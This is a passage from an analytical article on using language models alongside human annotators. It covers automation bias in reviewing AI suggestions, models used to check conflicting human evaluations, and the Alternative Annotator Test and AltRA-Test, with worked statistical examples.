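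People can also accept wrong suggestions when the right answer is clear. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emission figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those who had to supply the correct figure when they rejected a suggestion accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonus payments had no consistent effect. An annotation tool should therefore make a mark as easy to reject as to keep. In the ESA experiment, annotators could move a mark only by deleting it and making a new one. Zouhar and colleagues suggest telling annotators to leave marks that are roughly in the right place.

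Another solution is to hide the model's answers until the person has finished. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what text reveals about its speaker, did this to keep the first human judgments independent. The model still found labels that annotators had overlooked, such as "vegetarian" for a speaker who complained that a dish didn't look vegetarian. This order loses most of the time savings, but it lets researchers test the model against the first human judgments.

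### Using models to check people

A model can also help to find faulty human work. Gemini's marks led Almaghout and colleagues to suspect one round of their Hindi and Thai annotations. Huidrom and Belz (2025), in *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations*, tested a similar idea on three published human evaluations of text-generation systems. Two other teams had repeated each evaluation as closely as they could, and in each case one team's results agreed with the original while the other's contradicted it.

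The researchers had 12 panels of three or four models do the same evaluations. The panels generally agreed with one another, with the original study and with the repeat that supported it. For meeting summaries, the panels' average scores for the systems correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the original scores, and at about zero with the scores from the repeat that contradicted them. Huidrom and Belz conclude that models can indicate which of two conflicting human evaluations is more reliable, as long as several different models strongly agree.

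The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each evaluation covered only three to seven sources of text. The meeting study included human-written summaries, which the original annotators and the panels both scored far above the rest. Without those summaries, the panels' correlations with the original annotators' scores fall to between about 0.2 and 0.6. The contradictory repeat scored the human-written summaries below those of two automatic systems, which would have been a reason to check it even without the models. The nine panels in this case drew on only six models, so their scores were not independent of one another.

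Two teams' scores for reports on basketball games conflicted almost entirely over one system, which filled in fixed sentence templates. The original annotators ranked it last, and the second team's annotators ranked it first. On coherence, the two sets of scores have a correlation of −0.57 with this system included, but about 0.75 without it. The second team's annotators may have liked plain lists of results. This explanation fits the published scores better than Huidrom and Belz's suggestion that the second team may have accidentally reversed the sign of its scores. A model's disagreement with a round of human marks is a good reason to inspect those marks, but not to discard them.

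### The alternative annotator test

Researchers who want to replace annotators with a model need to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well the model and that person agree with the others. The test needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 texts.

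Suppose three editors, Ana, Ben and Cara, and a model each label the same 100 articles as slop or not. The test first leaves out Ana. If Ben and Cara label an article differently, Ana and the model each match one of them, so they tie. The model does better than Ana only when it agrees with both Ben and Cara and she doesn't, and she does better only in the reverse case.

Suppose that, out of 100 articles, the model disagrees with all three editors on 15. It agrees with the other two editors against Ana on 12 articles, against Ben on nine and against Cara on one. Ties count for both sides, so the model is at least as close to the other two editors as Ana is on 85% of articles. She is at least as close to them as the model is on 88%, which gives her a lead of 0.03.

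The test then subtracts an allowance for the cost of human work. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.20 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.10 for crowdworkers. A t-test checks whether the person's lead is significantly smaller than the allowance:

t = (lead − allowance) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of articles. To find s, one scores each article 1 if the person was closer, −1 if the model was closer and 0 for a tie, and takes the standard deviation. For Ana, s is 0.521:

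t = (0.03 − 0.20) / (0.521 / √100) ≈ −3.26

| Editor left out | Editor's lead | t | p-value | Does the model win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.03 | −3.26 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Ben | 0.06 | −2.86 | 0.003 | Yes |
| Cara | 0.14 | −1.59 | 0.06 | No |

The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people after a correction for multiple tests. Here it wins against two of the three editors and passes, even though every editor agreed with the others more often than the model did. With the crowdworker allowance of 0.10, it would win against none. A pass therefore means that the model is good enough given its lower cost, and it depends on how much the researchers value that saving.

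Calderon and colleagues tried six models, all from 2024 or earlier, on ten datasets of labels, scores and short descriptions. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one of the prompts tried. The researchers did not test marked passages, which would require measuring overlap instead of checking whether labels match.

### When passing means little

When the people agree weakly, a good model can fail the test and a useless one can pass. If the remaining annotators contradict each other, it is harder to tell who is closer to them, so a good model may fail for lack of evidence. Suppose instead that the three editors and the model all label articles by tossing a coin. Each editor will be closer than the model to the other two editors on about an eighth of articles, and the model will be closer on another eighth. The expected lead is zero, so with 100 articles and an allowance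 of 0.20, t is about −4. The model will usually pass because it is as good as another editor, even though all the labels are random. Calderon and colleagues advise researchers to report how well the people agreed and, when agreement is low, to use a smaller allowance and more texts.

Rare defects cause a similar problem even when people agree fairly well. Suppose all three editors call the same eight articles slop, and each also flags five that the others pass. A model that flags nothing trails each editor by only 0.03 and, with the expert allowance, easily beats all three. Something like this happened with summaries that people had scored for consistency, where 89% got the top score. A small Mistral model passed on this criterion because it also gave high scores very often, though across all the criteria its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. The researchers suggest giving rare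 labels more weight.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer test from a team that includes all three original researchers, handles this example better. It draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the model's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after, repeating this on random resamples of the texts. By default, the model passes if disagreement (1 − alpha) rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the resamples. In the example with rare slop, alpha would fall from 0.56 to about 0.24, so the model that flags nothing would fail.

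Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 collections of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and collection, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. On one collection of images with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

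This test also requires people to agree with each other reasonably well. In simulations, a model that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when agreement was lower. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, which would rule out the copy-editors' verdicts on slop.
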